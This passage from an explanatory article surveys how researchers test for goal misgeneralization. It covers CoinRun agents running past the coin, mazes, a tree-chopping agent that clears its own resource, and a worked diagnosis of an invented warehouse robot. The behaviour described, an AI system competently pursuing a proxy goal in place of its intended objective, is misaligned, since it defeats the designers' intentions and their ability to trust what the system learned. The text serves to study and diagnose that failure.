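5. Measure a *goal-blind baseline*, which is how often a robot that ignored the bin would deliver to it by accident.
6. Run many trials and count success, competent pursuit of the proxy, and breakdown separately.

The first step, listing what stayed constant during training, has no clear stopping point. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. The absence of a pandemic was constant throughout its training, but hardly anyone would have listed it.

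For the third step, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines exactly when a level distinguishes the intended objective from a proxy. A level θ is one layout of a game. Let V(π, θ) be the expected total reward of policy π on that level under the intended objective, with later rewards counting for less, and let V*(θ) be the highest value any policy can achieve there. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy also achieves V*(θ), and C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy achieves less than V*(θ) − C.

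Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese in a maze but may have learned a proxy goal, reaching the top left corner. If the cheese lies on the only shortest route to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner collects it as fast as one heading for the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing even though the cheese is not in the corner. If there are two equally short routes to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, the level is distinguishing by the definition, but a corner-seeking mouse may still happen to take the route with the cheese.

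Moving the goal is therefore not enough, and the test also needs a baseline. In the earlier example, after the bin was moved, the robot left 60 of 100 parcels in the old corner, put 25 in the bin and stalled with 15. The staff chose the bin's new positions at random, and some were right beside the old corner, so a robot heading for the corner could have put parcels in the bin by accident. To find the baseline, the team repeats the trials with the same bin positions but edits the bin out of the camera picture. If 22 parcels still land in the bin, nearly all of the 25 original deliveries were accidents. If only 2 do, the robot was probably heading for the bin in most of those 25. The team should also check that the number of stalls stays near 15, because editing the picture is also a distribution shift and could confuse the robot.

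A test also needs a standard for judging whether the agent pursues the proxy competently. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues required that the agent visibly keep its skills in the new setting and get close to the best possible score on some non-trivial task, so driving in circles would not qualify.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right. Touching a monster or another obstacle kills the character. The coin gives the only reward, and the level ends when the character takes it or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

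Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the platforms and monsters varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent that just moved right would have earned the same reward as one that sought the coin. For the test, they put the coin in a random place the agent could reach.

The agents generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. To distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal, the researchers separately counted how often an agent died or got stuck on levels like those used in training. In a presentation of the work, Langosco and colleagues also produced a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the agent's image input.

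The goal-blind baseline was how often an agent ran into an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed a visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline implied, so the coin apparently had some effect on where they went. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

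Figures from Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, show how misleading a success rate can be without a baseline. Their agent, trained in the same way, took the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which looks like partial success. But a crude policy that cycled at random between three rightward moves took it in 55.50%. If an agent seeks the coin in a share g of levels and always gets it there, and otherwise hits it by accident at a rate b, its success rate is

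s = g + (1 − g)·b

so g = (s − b)/(1 − b). With these figures, g is 3.63/44.5, or about 8%.

Even 8% may be too high. The crude policy doesn't avoid monsters, so it dies on levels where a skilled agent would survive and perhaps reach the coin by chance. Armstrong and colleagues think this difference in skill could explain the whole gap. Making the coin invisible gives a better baseline because it doesn't change the agent's skills. Their paper promotes their company's training method, but the comparison between these two policies doesn't depend on that method. They also describe an episode in which the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

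### "Move right" or "move to the wall"

The random-coin test rules out "get the coin" as a description of what the agents were doing, but more than one proxy goal still fits their behavior. In training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, beside a tall wall. In the test, an agent heading for the wall and an agent heading right would both run past the coin and finish in the same place.

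Langosco and colleagues separated the two with a wall that the agent could walk through. The table gives what each goal predicts.

| Goal | Coin at a random place, solid wall | Wall the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Move to the wall | Goes to the end of the level | Stops at the wall or comes back to it |
| Move right | Goes to the end of the level | Passes through and continues |

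The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. This is strong evidence against the goal "move to the wall". Even an agent that passed through 97% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of doing so 114 times in a row.

The agent's own estimate of its future reward suggested a different goal. Langosco and colleagues had used an *actor-critic* method, which trains two parts together: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic had estimated. After training, the critic does not directly control the agent's movements.

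On 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the agent walked through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had stood in training, but the actor kept moving right. So "near the wall" describes the critic's estimates well, "move right" describes the actor's behaviour, and neither matches the intended objective.

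An evaluator therefore can't identify an agent's goal just from where its value estimate is highest. Even if the critic valued the coin correctly, the actor might still have learned a different goal.

The wall test distinguishes between two candidate goals, but "move right" is itself ambiguous. The agent may be heading for the rightmost point it can reach, or it may just have a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles. Training gave it no reason to stop at the wall, because every successful episode had ended at the coin. A level where the agent must first go a long way left to get further right would help to tell these possibilities apart. Langosco and colleagues also propose a calculation for judging whether a path looks goal-directed at all.

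### Cheese in the corner

The first maze test has less of this problem. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, in mazes whose walls varied. When they put the cheese in a random place, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner. The way to a corner often leads left or down for a while, so a mouse that just pressed up and right would soon get stuck against a wall. Reaching the corner in new mazes is therefore better evidence that the mouse was heading for a place.

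Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a similar maze game and improved the test. In levels where the cheese was away from the corner, they scored the mouse on reaching the corner (the proxy) as well as on reaching the cheese (the intended objective). A high score for reaching the corner shows that the mouse could still navigate the levels where it missed the cheese, which good results in training levels can't establish.

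Another experiment compared 122 levels that had the same walls and starting point and differed only in where the cheese was. If the walls change too, a mouse may miss the cheese just because that maze is hard. With fixed walls, the evaluator can map which cheese positions the mouse reaches.

Their third addition was an upper limit. Some test levels had no solution, so even an ideal agent would fall short of a perfect score. They used agents trained only on distinguishing levels to estimate the best achievable score. If a goal-blind mouse reaches the cheese in 20% of levels and the best-trained mouse in 80%, a score of 50% is halfway between ignoring the cheese and seeking it as well as the levels allow.

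### Keys and Chests

In the tests so far, the proxy was a place or direction that happened to coincide with the goal. A proxy can also be a means to the goal. In Keys and Chests, an agent in a maze picks up keys and uses one to open each chest it reaches. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

In training, Langosco and colleagues supplied twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was the right strategy. In the test, they supplied twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

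That last behaviour resembles both an objective failure and a capability failure. The agent still pursued keys, but it could not distinguish a key in the maze from a picture of one it already had.

Reward is a poor measure in this test because collecting extra keys only delays the agent. Langosco and colleagues discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour for useless keys that delays the last chest by 100 steps reduces that chest's value by only about 10% (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The number of keys the agent collects beyond the number of chests would be a more sensitive measure.

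Comparing rewards between training and test can also mislead if the maximum number of chests an agent can open changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this by using 3 keys and 10 chests in familiar levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind, so a lower score in distinguishing levels isn't due to a lower maximum reward.

### The yellow gem and the red line

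In the second maze test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of the mazes where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line (n = 102). This would be an objective failure if the designers had wanted the agent to seek lines, but the training would have been the same if they had wanted it to seek yellow things.

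In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) used more than 1,000 agents to examine the obvious interpretation, that the agent had learned colour rather than shape. They first found a problem in the original game, whose software shrinks each picture before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line vanish completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time.

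The flaw weakens the result but probably doesn't explain all of the 89%. Suppose an agent has no preference, goes to whichever object it can see, and chooses at random if it sees both or neither. It would pick the gem in 50% of mazes plus half the difference between how often the two objects are visible, which is ½ × (80 − 50) = 15 points. The total is 65%, whether or not the objects tend to be out of view in the same mazes.

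Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. They measured their goal-blind baseline with an invisible object, which an agent stepped on in about 20% of runs on its way to the line. An agent that pursued only the gem would therefore still touch the other object first about 20% of the time, so they counted a score of 80% as a full preference. They measured competence by average episode length. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach a goal, compared with 96 for random movement.

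Most of the agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in 2022. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many preferred it to the gem. An agent that had learned "yellow" should have chosen the gem in both cases.

The way a computer stores colour seems to explain the agents' choices. An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has a high value in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. If it uses only the green grid, a red line is hard to detect, so the yellow gem is the only target. If it uses only the red grid, the same is true of a green line. In a version with a black background, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

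The remaining variation had other causes. Agents trained on a red line against black split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek couldn't explain. They had expected no ambiguity from these agents, since a red line appears in only one grid.

So "prefers colour to shape" described the first agent's behaviour fairly well but predicted poorly what agents would do with other colours. The agents had learned something narrower than "colour", which is a category from human vision. Agents from the same training procedure could also differ, so testing one trained agent isn't enough to show what the procedure produces.

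The newest and most systematic test, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), found the opposite preference, with shape tending to matter more than colour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then trained some of them to reach a second object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and counted how often it reached each object or neither within 200 steps.

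They also asked whether an agent's choices fit together. They gave each object a score for each agent, and predicted that the agent would choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents had never faced such choices in training, so they could well have behaved erratically. Their consistency is a good reason to describe them as having preferences, even if it is unclear how best to describe those preferences. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one random seed per agent.

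### A misleading partner

The agent that followed a misleading partner past the coloured spheres is a clear case of objective failure because it scored far below random movement. An agent that breaks down should do about as well as one that wanders or stands still. To do far worse, an agent must keep choosing the wrong sphere, which it can do reliably only if something leads it there.

Shah and colleagues tested the agent with three programmed partners: one that knew the order of the five spheres, one that moved at random, and one that always went to a wrong sphere. They ran each pairing in 100 worlds.

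The upside-down view served as a control, and the same trained network could not act competently under it. So "objective failure" and "capability failure" describe how an agent behaves under a particular shift, not a permanent property of the agent.

"Follow the partner" may still not be the best description of the goal. During training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through, and the agent learned to continue in the order it had seen. This looks more like copying a demonstration than staying close to the partner. The tests can't distinguish these two goals because the partner was always present. A test that could distinguish them would remove the misleading partner halfway and check whether the agent continues in the wrong order.

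It is also unclear whether the agent could have done better. Its past rewards gave it the information it needed, but in training the partner was always right when present, so the agent never had to learn to stop following it. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent be able to reach the intended goal, and the fact that it navigates well doesn't by itself establish this.

### Chopping down the last tree

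In the examples above, the researchers caused the shift. In another game by Shah and colleagues, the agent caused it by getting better at its task. The agent moves on a grid with up to ten trees and earns 1 for each tree it chops. If n trees are standing and n is below ten, the probability that a new tree appears in the next step is

max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The chance that a new tree grows at each step is about 29% with nine trees standing, 22% with five, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. So the best long-term policy is to leave trees standing when few remain.

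The agent learned continuously, without a separate test phase, so Shah and colleagues treated all its experience up to a given moment as its training data. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, and the grid usually stayed full. Any improvement in chopping increased the reward, so learning to chop as fast as possible and learning to chop sustainably required much the same changes in behavior. As the agent improved, trees became scarce for the first time. It chopped the remaining trees too, and in most copies of the game it cleared the grid. It then received almost no reward for a long period before it learned to limit its chopping.

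To measure what the agent tended to do at each stage, the researchers placed it on grids with a fixed number of trees, where a new tree grew as soon as it chopped one. If ρ is the agent's reward, ρ_random that of random movement and ρ_greedy that of a policy that always goes for trees, its affinity for trees is

(ρ − ρ_random) / (ρ_greedy − ρ_random)

An agent that scores 40 when a randomly moving agent scores 10 and a greedy agent scores 50 has an affinity of 0.75. Just before the collapse, the agent had a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three remained. At the end of training, its affinity was near zero with up to six trees and rose sharply at seven.

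An affinity near zero can mean that the agent can't chop well, as at the beginning of training, or that it can but usually doesn't, as at the end when trees were scarce. The trained agent's high affinity with seven or more trees shows that it had the skill. Measuring affinity only at low numbers of trees would not have distinguished the two cases.

The collapse is less clearly an objective failure than the case of the partner. The agent had hardly any experience of scarcity and arguably had not yet learned the skill of managing a small stock of trees. Its slow recovery fits that account, but it also had very little to learn from in an empty grid. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent still destroyed all the trees, and recovery was then impossible.

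### Staged failures and ordinary systems

These tests show that objective failures can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary systems. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were designed to produce the failure. The CoinRun levels and the mazes were also designed to produce it. The partner-following agent is an exception, since another team had built it to study learning by imitation. But it became an example because it failed, and nobody has counted the comparable agents that didn't fail.

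Shah and colleagues suggest that testers vary the features that were constant in a system's training and record what fraction leads to an objective failure. That rate would depend on which constants the evaluators thought to list. Brown and Young came closer to such a rate than earlier work by testing every pair of objects instead of picking the revealing ones. But many of their pairs contained neither of an agent's training goals, so there was no correct choice against which to count a failure.

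A successful result also rules out only the proxy that the evaluators thought to test. If the warehouse robot finds the bin against the south wall, it was not simply heading for the north-east corner, but it may have been heading for anything red. The team could next put a red crate against one wall and a grey bin against another. If the robot goes to the bin, it may still be responding only to the bin's shape, height or label, so the team would need to vary those too.

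## Deciding whether capability or objective failed

To classify a failure, an evaluator needs a count of where the agent ended up and a rule for when a pattern of outcomes amounts to pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare how well an agent's movements are explained by it pursuing a goal and by it only reacting to what is in front of it. Shah and colleagues add a condition about what the system could do after a little more training.

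### Agent or device

Langosco and colleagues take their comparison from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People usually explain a planet's path by physical mechanisms and an animal's by its beliefs and goals. *Agents and Devices* turns this distinction into two mathematical descriptions of a system. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* is described by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description given the system's behaviour.

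Langosco and colleagues apply this to a trajectory τ, the course of one trial. For each reward function R on a list, they calculate the probability p(τ|R) that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. They weight each result by η(R), the plausibility of that reward function in advance, and do the same for a list of devices d:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) · η(d)

Under their definition, an objective failure occurs if the reward in the new setting is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over the agent's trajectories. If w is the probability assigned to "agent" before seeing the trajectory, the probability afterwards is

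P(agent|τ) = w·p_agt / (w·p_agt + (1 − w)·p_dev)

Suppose a robot on a floor with 100 squares can move in four directions, and it takes 20 steps along the only shortest route to one corner. If it was heading without error for one of the squares, and each was equally likely to be its goal, the probability of this path is 1/100. If it moved at random, the probability is (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Pursuing a goal explains the path far better than moving at random, even after allowing for 100 possible goals.

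Langosco and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid. They generated the trajectories by rule instead of training agents. For the objective failure, the trajectory took the shortest path to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. For the capability failure, it moved at random for 50 steps, but if it crossed the route from the original start to the goal, it followed that route. Agents and devices could both make random slips. A device could detect only whether the cell ahead of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

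| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Reported P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Objective failure | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Success with a moved goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable trajectory. With w = ½ and natural logarithms, the row for the capability failure gives

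e⁻⁷² / (e⁻⁷² + e⁻⁶⁹) = 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047

The reported figure is 0.0674, and rounding could account for the difference. If 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers, the true gap between them could be anywhere from 2 to 4, giving a probability between 0.018 and 0.12. A gap of 2.63 gives 0.0674. The paper doesn't state w, so a w slightly above ½ could also explain the difference. The classification is the same either way, but it is much less certain than the others. The odds are about 14 to 1 for "device" in this row and more than 3 million to 1 for "agent" in the other three.

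The result also depends on which devices and goals are on the lists. With four kinds of cell and four directions, a quarter of possible devices move right whenever the cell ahead is empty. A device therefore explains a straight run to the right across an open floor very well, whereas an agent heading for one particular square starts with a probability of about 1 in 400. The method would probably classify the run as a device's behaviour even if the robot would have steered around a shelf to reach the same square, so trials with obstacles are more informative.

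An evaluator can also mistake a capability failure for an objective failure. A robot that drives to the same doorway every time and jams there looks as if it is pursuing the doorway, because the list of possible goals includes every accessible square. The evaluator could widen the doorway and see whether the robot drives through.

Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only for the grid. They say that sensible weights for the possible objectives are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments. For most systems, therefore, nobody can compute the probabilities, and the comparison is useful only as a way of thinking about the evidence.

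### Testing capability by further training

Shah and colleagues call a system capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there, by prompting or a little further training, is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. They call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if it already performs that task well without tuning. In an objective failure, then, the system is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

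Shah and colleagues' definition of capability needs no list of reward functions or devices, so it applies to any learning system, including classifiers. One way to carry out the test on a classifier is to retrain its last layer, using a network with random weights for comparison. Shah and colleagues call the definition provisional, and they don't specify how quick "quickly" is.

The two criteria give different results for a robot that drives expertly to the old corner but can't distinguish the bin from a wall. Suppose the team moves the bin and paints it the same pale grey as the wall behind it, so the camera shows only a faint outline. A goal explains the robot's path well, so this is an objective failure by the agent-or-device criterion. But when the team trains the robot on 50 deliveries to the grey bin, the robot learns no faster than an untrained one, so this is a capability failure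 by the criterion of Shah and colleagues.

The first answer is more useful for predicting where tomorrow's parcels will go, and the second for repairing the robot, which needs to learn to see grey bins.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a newer definition, which has no tuning condition. It calls an agent robustly capable over a set of conditions if its policy is optimal in every one of them. An agent's goal misgeneralises if it meets two requirements:

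- in the training conditions, it is robustly capable with respect to the training objective
- in the new conditions, it is robustly capable with respect to some other objective, but its policies are very suboptimal for the training objective.

By this definition, the robot's failure with the grey bin is an objective failure, as long as some policy could find the bin from the camera image. If the image contained no trace of the bin, even the best policy would usually miss it, and the robot's policy might not do much worse.

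Taken literally, the definition excludes nearly every trained system, because even a robot that drops only one parcel in 500 is not optimal. The definition is meant to support a proof about two objectives that have the same optimal policies in every training condition but diverge substantially elsewhere. The proof shows that if the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, it may return one that pursues the wrong objective in new conditions. To diagnose a real robot, an evaluator would have to replace "optimal" with something like "nearly as good as the best known policy".

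The table compares the definitions on four cases, and its last column uses this looser sense of "optimal". In each case, the robot worked well in training but fails to deliver to the moved bin.

| Robot's behaviour | Agent or device | With the tuning condition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives around shelves to the corner and quickly learns to use the bin | Objective failure | Objective failure | Objective failure |
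| Drives around shelves to the corner but can't distinguish the bin from the wall | Objective failure | Capability failure | Objective failure |
| Runs straight across an open floor to the wall and quickly learns to use the bin | Possibly a device | Objective failure | Objective failure |
| Wanders at random | Capability failure | Capability failure | Capability failure |

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the question

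All of these definitions assume that an evaluator can separate what a system pursues from how well it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two. They were studying how a machine might infer people's preferences, but the argument applies to any policy.

A policy π can be described as the output of a planner p given a reward function R, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the system's skill, bias and error. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π.

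For the robot that drives to the old corner, the following explanations all fit:

- It gets reward for reaching the corner, and it plans well.
- It gets reward for reaching the bin, but it plans badly whenever the bin has moved.
- It has no reward at all and follows a fixed routine.
- It gets reward for each action it actually takes, and it always takes the best-rewarded next action.
- It is penalised for reaching the corner, and it always chooses the worst plan available.

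Observing the robot in more warehouses would not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer already knows what the robot would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which planner and reward are right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both. Applying the planner p to the reward R must produce the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The fixed routine is about as simple as possible because it adds only a few instructions to the policy. A more reasonable explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite either, because reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner takes only a few more instructions.

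This part of their argument is less certain than the theorem. Simplicity depends on the programming language, and they assume one in which these basic operations are short. They also conjecture that reasonable explanations are more complex, and support this with evidence that human judgements of rationality are complicated and variable.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In their grid calculation, Langosco and colleagues assume that an agent takes the best action for its goal except for random slips. The calculation therefore leaves out an agent that seeks the bin but makes the same mistake every time. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that otherwise drives well, but the robot's path did not show that it was true.

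Someone diagnosing an AI system can also experiment with prompts and further training, which the theorem does not cover. If training on 50 examples turns almost complete failure into almost complete success, while an untrained system learns very little from the same examples, then the original system probably had some relevant skill already.

This reply makes the theorem matter less in practice but does not refute it. If we extended the planner to include how the system responds to further training, many explanations would fit again. The tuning test also assumes that brief training can redirect an existing skill more easily than it can create a new one. Comparing the system with one trained from scratch checks part of that assumption.

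### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Goal-directedness can also be a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Roughly, it is how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a goal noisily than by assuming it chooses at random.

Suppose a robot at a junction can go in four directions, only one of which leads to the corner. If it always goes towards the corner, the goal predicts its choice with certainty, and the gain over chance is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it takes that direction 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the best noisy model of corner-seeking gives an average gain of

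0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 + ln 4 ≈ 0.45

If it chooses each direction equally often, the gain is zero.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure doesn't change when the goal's utility is rescaled, and that it is zero for anything the system can't influence, so a robot can't score highly for pursuing sunshine. To avoid the trivial explanation that a system gets reward for whatever actions it takes, they can define goals over other variables, such as the places the robot visits, rather than the actions themselves. They tested the measure in small-scale experiments and suggest later applying it to what happens inside a neural network.

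A model may still score low on the intended goal because it lacks skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes its measure conditional on capability, scoring how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Suppose random choices would solve 20% of a set of tasks, and separate tests of the required skills predict that a model using those skills fully would solve 80%. If the model solves 50%, then on a simple scale it has used half of its ability, (50 − 20)/(80 − 20). A weaker model that solves 40% could get the maximum score if its skill tests predicted no more than 40%.

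Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. It does show that evaluators should allow for a third explanation, that a system has the necessary skills but leaves them partly unused without pursuing another goal. Diagnosing an objective failure therefore requires evidence of another goal as well as evidence that the skills are intact.

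*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also treats capability as a confounder. The study first gave a language model agent standard capability tests, then altered its environment and introduced tasks with several goals. The agent coped with alterations that left the difficulty unchanged, but it was sensitive to harder tasks and to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. Alterations that preserve difficulty are a useful control because, if performance still falls, the evaluator can't attribute the fall to difficulty alone.

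### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The division of error into bias and variance by Hägele and colleagues is another possible diagnostic. They define error-incoherence, over a set of questions, as

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A value of 0 means all the error is consistent across attempts, and a value of 1 means none of it is.

One of their experiments closely resembles the split between capability and objective. They trained small language models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The models then generated whole sequences of steps themselves. As the models became larger, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, the task had a single known objective, with no proxy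 that the models could easily have learned instead.

They also found that averaging the model's probabilities over E attempts at a question reduced variance in proportion to 1/E and left bias unchanged. An evaluator can use this as an easy test. If averaging many attempts corrects most of the errors, a consistent wrong goal is a poor explanation for them. The method works for questions but not for many physical actions, because a robot often can't undo one attempt before making the next.

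Consistent error can itself have two sources, which Hägele and colleagues write as

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first term is how far the model departs, on average, from the training objective, and a large value may indicate an objective failure. The second is how far the training objective departs from what the designers intended, and a large value indicates a flawed specification. They thought the second term was negligible in their tasks, but it could be large for a system with a badly designed reward.

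### Steering a maze-solving network from inside

An evaluator can also look for the goal inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards cheese. The network processes each picture through layers that contain grids of numbers called channels, some of which track the location of the cheese.

The researchers tested whether the network used the cheese-tracking channels by running it on one maze and recording the values in those channels. They then ran it on a different maze and replaced the channels' values with the recorded ones. If the mouse then headed for the place where the cheese had been in the first maze, the channels were helping to direct it.

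This gave the researchers only partial control over the mouse. When they copied values from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, the mouse mostly went to the top right, where the cheese had been in training. This suggests that a learned tendency to go to the top right competed with the channels' influence on its route.

Replacing values gives stronger evidence than a *probe*, a simple model that evaluators train to read information from a network's activity. A probe can find information that the network never uses, but if replacing values changes the mouse's route, those values affect the network's behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses probes to test whether goal-relevant information is present before and after a model reasons.

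Either method could help explain why the robot with the grey bin failed. If channels in its network marked the bin's new position while it drove to the old corner, the robot would be detecting the bin but not driving to it. If the evaluator found no such channels, the robot might be unable to detect the bin, or it might store the information in a form she had not thought to look for.

### Diagnosing the warehouse robot

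The table gives invented results for the robot in two tests of 200 trials each, one with the bin moved and one with the lights dimmed. The team then trained the robot a little more in the new conditions and ran another 200 trials.

| Test | Reached the bin | Went elsewhere | Got stuck | Reached the bin after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin moved | 22 | 164 (old corner) | 14 | 186 |
| Dim light | 40 | 12 | 148 | 61 |

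Splitting error into consistent and inconsistent parts doesn't separate these two failures well. We can treat the trials as repeated attempts at one task and record only whether the robot reached the bin, went elsewhere or got stuck. With squared error, the inconsistent part is the variance, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the outcomes, and the total error is twice the failure rate. With the bin moved, the variance is 1 − (0.11² + 0.82² + 0.07²) = 0.31 and the total error is 1.78, so 17% of the error is inconsistent, compared with 26% in dim light.

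If the evaluator instead recorded where the robot got stuck, and the place was different in each of the 148 trials, the figure for dim light would rise to 60%. The result depends heavily on how she groups the outcomes, so the destinations and the effects of tuning are better evidence here.

With the bin moved, the goal-blind baseline was 20 deliveries in 200 trials. After correcting for accidental deliveries, the robot apparently sought the bin in about 1% of trials ((0.11 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10)). Allowing for chance variation in both counts, the true figure could be as high as about 8%. The robot could still navigate, since it drove to the old corner in 82% of trials.

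After tuning, the robot delivered 186 parcels to the bin, compared with 30 for a robot trained from scratch on the same data. This is a difference of 78 percentage points, with a margin of about 6 points for chance, so the robot meets the tuning condition of Shah and colleagues. Its routes to one corner, from varied starting points and around shelves, are also much easier to explain by a goal than by a few fixed reactions. It doesn't reach the corner optimally, but it meets the looser version of the 2026 definition. The diagnosis of an objective failure is therefore very secure. The robot also had a small capability failure, getting stuck in 14 trials.

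The robot's goal is less certain, since a lamp or a poster in the corner would explain the same trips. The success of tuning also doesn't establish that the robot could already find the bin, because being able to drive gives it an advantage over an untrained robot in learning any new destination. The team could check this by training another copy, on the same amount of data, to deliver to a blue crate it had never seen. If that copy learned just as quickly, the 186 deliveries would mainly show that the robot learns new destinations easily.

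In dim light, the most likely diagnosis is a capability failure. The robot got stuck in 74% of trials and rarely went to any destination other than the bin. Tuning raised its deliveries from 40 to 61, a gain of 10.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8.5. The gain is probably real, but the robot still failed in more than two-thirds of trials. Its 40 original deliveries don't show what its goal was, because the bin was still in the corner.

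This diagnosis is only moderately secure, because failed tuning is weaker evidence than successful tuning. Different examples or a better learning rate might have brought out an ability that this attempt missed. The team also doesn't know how many deliveries a robot trained from scratch in dim light would make. About 60 would mean that the original robot's training gave it no advantage, while only 5 would mean that the original robot had kept some useful ability, even though it rarely succeeded.

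A robot described as "stuck" may also be pursuing a goal. If collisions cost reward in training, it may have learned to stop whenever it can't see clearly, which would be competent pursuit of an unintended goal. Recordings would help to show this, since a robot that has learned to stop may stand still in an open aisle rather than spin its wheels against a shelf. Finally, the camera may not show enough in dim light for any policy to succeed. The team can check this by having a person steer the robot using only the camera picture.

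## How the mix of training situations decides which goal is learned

The warehouse robot could learn to head for the north-east corner because the bin stood there in every training run. The team can test this explanation by training several new robots and moving the bin in a different share of each robot's runs, such as 0%, 1%, 10% and so on. If only the robots that often trained with a moved bin later go to the bin when it is moved, the training mix caused the difference. As in a dose-response study in medicine, the team varies the dose, which is the share of training situations that separate the proxy from the goal, and measures the response, which is the behavioural objective.

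### Coins, cheese and shields

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin at the right-hand end of most training levels and at a random place in the rest. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of levels, agents ran past it far less often in the test, and larger shares reduced this further. Shah and colleagues likewise found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun.

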